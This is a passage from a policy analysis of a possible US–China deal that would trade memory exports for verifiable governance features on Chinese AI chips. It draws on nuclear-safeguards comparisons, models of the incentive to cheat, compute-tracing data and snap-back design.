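The findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of help depends on its kind. Fuel and finished reactors make the recipient dependent on the supplier, while enrichment plants and training build the recipient's own capability. In the chip trade, memory stacks and repairs are like fuel, and teaching CXMT to stack memory would be like building an enrichment plant. None of these studies can settle the question for China, which had nuclear weapons before the civil trade began and already makes its own accelerators.

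### Where the comparison holds

Nuclear exports come from few suppliers, and not all of them compete by offering looser conditions, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets common ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (2006) describes the group's two lists, one of reactors, fuel and fuel-making plants and another of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. High-bandwidth memory and EUV machines come from even fewer suppliers.

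The nuclear group has still had trouble staying united. After the United States stopped fuelling the American-built reactors at Tarapur in India, France supplied the fuel, and later China and Russia did. Competition between suppliers can also weaken the conditions they set. Earlier US administrations wanted Saudi Arabia to accept stronger inspections or give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for an agreement. Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* reports that some observers say the Trump administration is reconsidering these conditions. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to agree on what China must do to receive chip supplies, but their common rules so far mainly cover which supplies to refuse.

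**Countable goods.** Inspectors at a nuclear plant check whether any material is missing with a simple balance:

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result is never exactly zero, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms. The IAEA regards 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to count, since they are separate objects and each can have its own key. A cheat would also need far more of them. Matching 10,000 H100s would mean diverting about 16,700 Ascend 910Cs, which is 1.1 percent of this year's expected output.

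The comparison with nuclear safeguards holds less well for chips that inspectors have not counted. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth. In 2003, such samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that it had not declared. Chips leave no comparable trace, so Aarne and Petrie want a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. They expect national intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from it, as those agencies already look for undeclared nuclear weapons technology.

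The number of chips that matters would also change, while the amount of plutonium that matters stays at eight kilograms. If better algorithms halved the hardware needed for a dangerous model every year, that number would fall from 16,700 to about 2,100 in three years. However, chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so verifiers would not need to track them for as long as plutonium.

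### Where it fails

Nuclear rules have a clear target because everyone recognises a nuclear explosion. Governments have not agreed which AI models are too dangerous to train, so Washington and Beijing could argue for years about whether a breach had happened. Baker and colleagues also warn that verifying a limit on training would not show whether the limit reduces the danger.

A buyer that wants reactors only for electricity also loses little by accepting inspections. Developers train civilian and military AI models on the same hardware, often in the same building, so a rule against military use would be much harder to apply to AI chips than to fuel rods.

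The comparison is weakest on dependence on foreign suppliers. The countries that accepted the strictest safeguards usually could not build reactors or enrich uranium themselves. The United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear industry, even agreed in 2009 to give up enrichment and reprocessing. China, by contrast, could still make chips if foreign supplies were cut off, though its production would slow.

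China's nuclear history suggests making the demands in a different order. In 1984, eight years before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China said it would ask foreign customers to accept safeguards on its nuclear exports. For chips, it could begin by requiring attestation on the Ascends that Huawei sells abroad, then list some commercial data centres at home. Washington would have to decide how much memory to offer for those first steps, since neither would reveal anything about China's military computing.

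## Reasons to evade the features or fit them selectively

A government's incentives change once it has signed an agreement. Beijing would already have some of its memory or tariff relief and could question whether it had to put features on every chip, while Washington could question whether it had to deliver the rest of what it had promised.

### When cheating pays

The participation condition, B > C, decides whether China signs. Whether either side then keeps its word depends on the compliance condition:

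G < p × L

A government can expect to gain from cheating if G > pL, where G is what it gains by cheating unnoticed, p is the chance that the other side catches it, and L is how much worse off it is if caught than if nobody had noticed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies nearly the same rule to companies deciding whether to obey data-protection law.

The numbers in this example are invented. China promises to put governance features on all its accelerators for 24 months, in return for imported memory worth $2.4 billion to Beijing. Leaving the features off some chips would be worth $500 million. Verifiers have a 50 percent chance of noticing, and if they do, Washington stops the remaining deliveries. Beijing considers cheating after four months.

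| | $100 million of memory a month | All the memory at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deliveries lost if caught | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Expected loss (50 percent) | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Beijing's better choice | Comply | Cheat |

Monthly deliveries stop deterring cheating near the end of the deal. China's expected loss from cheating shrinks by $50 million a month, and with ten deliveries left it only equals the gain. After that, China would do better to cheat. If verifiers needed three months to confirm a violation, that point would come three months sooner. Washington would have to renew the deal before then or hold back a large final payment. A single delivery could also deter cheating if Washington had another penalty available, such as a tariff that would cost China more than $1 billion.

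Detection does not have to be very likely to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. Complying is worth 2.5 to each, an unnoticed breakout 3.2, and being caught 1.0, because the other side then resumes the race. An unnoticed breakout gains a country 0.7 over complying, but being caught lowers its payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it (0.7 ÷ 2.2). A government that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68 percent of the time. Three independent inspections, each with a 32 percent chance of detection, would raise the chance of catching it to 69 percent (1 − 0.68³), although a secret training run might be over before the third.

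Gan also finds that deterrence weakens during a pause, because both countries keep adding computing power. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated at the start, but 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. Verifiers would then have less time to detect the cheating and would need to spend more. After about 19 months in the example, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after about 32 months, which is an argument for cheap checks such as attestation. These times depend on values Gan chose for illustration.

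### Aarne and Petrie's model of leaving

Aarne and Petrie ask a similar question in Appendix B of their 2025 report. Two major powers have an agreement that is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and the race restarts. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. A government complies if

W × (1 − d) × q < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, d is the risk of catastrophe and q is the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win.

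This formula has no separate term for the chance of detection, but quick detection keeps q close to 50 percent because the other side can respond before the cheater builds a lead. In the main example, with W at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above 74 percent. The table shows how much this threshold depends on the assumptions.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
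|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

A government that valued winning at 3 would cheat even if detection were immediate and the race an even one.

Aarne and Petrie also offer a simplified rule that nobody should cheat once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 ÷ W, but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1 ÷ W. For a government that values winning at W = 3, the threshold is 67 percent, not 33, so the rule makes an agreement look safer than it is when the prize is large.

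The paper lists several other limits of its model. A government would probably prefer losing the race to a catastrophe that kills its population. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example falls from 74 to 68 percent. The model also treats every violation as a complete break, but a government might refuse one inspection or run a small forbidden experiment.

The assumption of an equal agreement matters more for China. If a deal with checks only on Chinese chips were worth 0.3 to Beijing, as in the earlier illustration, Beijing would gain from cheating once it offered a 22 percent chance of winning (0.3 ÷ 1.35). The terms that make Beijing reluctant to sign would also make it willing to cheat at lower odds of winning.

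The United States has many times China's computing power, so it would probably be more tempted than China to cheat on an equal agreement. If cheating gave it an 80 percent chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.08, slightly more than complying. It would then stay in the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent.

### What Beijing would be tempted to do

Beijing would be most tempted to leave the features off military and intelligence chips. The armed forces would not want a chip that reports to foreigners, even if they had no plans to break the rules. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's newsletter criticising a proposed US–China pause, lists who would inspect military-linked sites among the questions that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle.

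Verifiers who counted chips at the packaging plants would probably notice if tens of thousands never appeared in the registry. They would have more trouble proving why, since chips do fail and get lost. Aarne and Petrie therefore want failed devices sent to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it easier to spot false claims that chips had been scrapped.

Fitting the features on only some production lines would save money as well as preserve secrecy. Leaving them off 500,000 chips would save $500 million to $1 billion, at the assumed cost of $1,000 to $2,000 per chip (5 to 10 percent of $20,000). China could fit Huawei's chips and not Cambricon's, or sell an export version of the Ascend with the features and a home version without them. Detection is likely for now, because the designers all depend on SMIC's advanced lines. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors visit chip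 plants at random and check that the registered machines are still on the registered lines.

Chinese chipmakers could legally leave the features out of some chips. An agreement has to set how powerful a chip must be before it needs them, and chipmakers design chips to stay within such limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. Huawei could mass-produce a chip just below the limit. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate the limits continually. Aarne and Petrie would also exempt gaming chips, because they think verifiers and intelligence agencies would notice a state or a large company buying enough of them to matter.

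China might not be cheating if it left an agreement after getting the benefits, since most treaties allow withdrawal. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, argues that China's net advantage lies in slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. If so, Beijing could sign a pause intending to leave it. This is a judgement about motives, and Beijing's record on nuclear safeguards is more mixed than that judgement suggests. But Beijing would lose less by leaving once Chinese companies could make enough memory themselves.

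### Finding the chips that already exist

Beijing could also declare only part of its existing computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect the third to fail first as dangerous models come to need less hardware. Inspectors can shut down a data centre they know about and watch the few factories that make advanced chips. To find a hidden data centre, they have to distinguish it from ordinary buildings.

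Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report how much of the world's AI computing power public information can trace.

| | Millions of chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other smaller or unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Traced to a particular site | About 3 | 15% |

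The "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which gives the same total of about 20 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts all mainland buyers into one category, so these figures don't identify who owns any of the Chinese chips. The totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a correction in April that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents wrongly counted under other owners, almost as many as China's entire recorded stock.

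The Chinese figure also seems to leave out smuggled chips, since it matches Epoch AI's published share of just over 5 percent, which excludes them. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to 1.78 million, so a census of only the recorded chips would miss 37 percent. Beijing might not be able to produce an honest census even if it wanted to, because companies that declared restricted chips could expose their smugglers to American prosecutors, although reselling the chips is legal inside China.

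Physical searches work best on large sites. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, but one with 10,000 needs equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government was trying to hide it. Above that, concealment becomes difficult. Epoch AI has estimated from outside the capacity of Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Even an underwater data centre would need so much hands-on maintenance that the repair work might give it away, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

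A government inspectorate would probably do better than these figures suggest. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, and the 10,000 threshold comes from a single analysis of satellite images. Verifiers could also compare suppliers' records with the declarations, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and interview the people who build data centres. Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory, because one training run could be split across small hidden sites.

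If verifiers accounted for every new chip, older undeclared chips would matter less each year. The smuggled chips were more than a third of China's stock at the end of 2025, but they are about a seventh of the Institute for Progress's current estimate of that stock. This is less reassuring if better algorithms let old chips train more dangerous models.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement or what should happen after verifiers find a violation. Both questions matter for the compliance condition. Their work therefore bears on p but not on L.

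### What Washington would be tempted to do

Most American violations would be easy to see, because Washington publishes its export rules and tariffs. If it withheld promised memory, Huawei would notice when the next shipment failed to arrive. With detection nearly certain, Washington's compliance would depend almost entirely on how much it stood to lose.

The United States has often been willing to leave a deal and lose the monitoring that came with it. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal it had made with Iran three years earlier and restored its sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. It has reversed its chip policy even faster. Within days of the Busan truce, Trump signalled that he would allow limited Nvidia sales to China and then reversed course, according to *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025).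 A president who breaks a chip deal might win immediate praise in Congress, while a successor would have to deal with the loss of information about Chinese chips.

Washington could also comply with the wording of the deal but replace the old controls with new ones. For example, it could lift the memory rule and then sanction the packaging plant that receives the stacks. Washington is already rebuilding its emergency tariffs under a different law. Beijing would notice, but the two governments could argue for months about whether the new measure broke the agreement. A promise about results would be harder to dispute. If Washington promised that Huawei would receive 250,000 stacks a quarter, a shortfall would break the promise whichever rule caused it.

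Beijing would find it hard to detect spying through the checks. A verifier who sees which data centres are growing learns something about Chinese industry and perhaps about the army. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Chinese officials negotiating over inspectors at SMIC would know of that case. China would be tempted to do the same if its inspectors visited American data centres.

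Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model includes only the money spent on monitoring, so it probably understates how hard agreement is. Beijing could do little to raise the chance of catching a spy, so it would do better to limit what a spy could learn, for example by insisting on chips that output only yes or no.

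### Making compliance the better choice

The exchange should happen in stages, with each delivery small compared with what is still to come and made only after a check on the previous one. That protects Washington, but Beijing needs protection too, since Huawei's largest costs come first. Washington could compensate for the design work early with a small tariff cut and tie memory deliveries to finished chips. When North Korea's deal collapsed, it had been waiting years for reactors and had little to lose.

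Washington could license memory exports for three months at a time, with a new licence for each batch. This would make exports easy to stop, perhaps too easy, because a distracted or hostile official could break the agreement by failing to process an application. It would be better to renew the licence automatically unless the verifiers reported a violation, because Washington would then have to break its promise publicly.

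Exempting some military chips from monitoring would reduce what China gains by cheating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Beijing values its first 75,000 unmonitored chips at $2 billion, because the armed forces need them, and the next 75,000 at $300 million. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a complete ban on unmonitored chips holds only if Beijing would lose more than $4.6 billion by being caught. If the agreement exempts the first 75,000, a loss of just over $600 million is enough. Verifiers would still have to count the exempt chips, and Washington would have to accept that they could be used for forbidden work.

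**Snap-back of controls** means that the old restrictions return automatically after a violation. Under the Iran deal, any of the main parties could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, but China and Russia called the move invalid. A clause on chips would therefore have to bind the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in advance, because their companies would have to stop deliveries and repairs.

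A threat to restore everything would also be hard to believe after a minor breach. Gan points out that a government will respond only if responding leaves it better off. In the example, resuming the race recovers strategic value of 1.2 at an extra cost and risk of 0.8, so the threat is credible. It would not be if those numbers were reversed. Few presidents would restart a trade war over 200 missing Ascends. The agreement could set smaller penalties for smaller breaches:

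- If a declaration is late, the next delivery waits until it arrives.
- If more than 1 percent of new chips are missing, deliveries stop until inspectors have accounted for them.
- If verifiers find an undeclared data centre, all the suspended controls return.

Cheating need not end the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust, though the other side would wonder how many other sites it had missed.

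Beijing would need a snap-back of its own, and the simplest would be for Chinese chips to stop responding to verifiers when Washington withheld a delivery. This would deprive Washington of the information it had bargained for, at no loss to China. Beijing might also be tempted to use it in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, so the agreement would have to specify which American breaches justified it and how long it could last.
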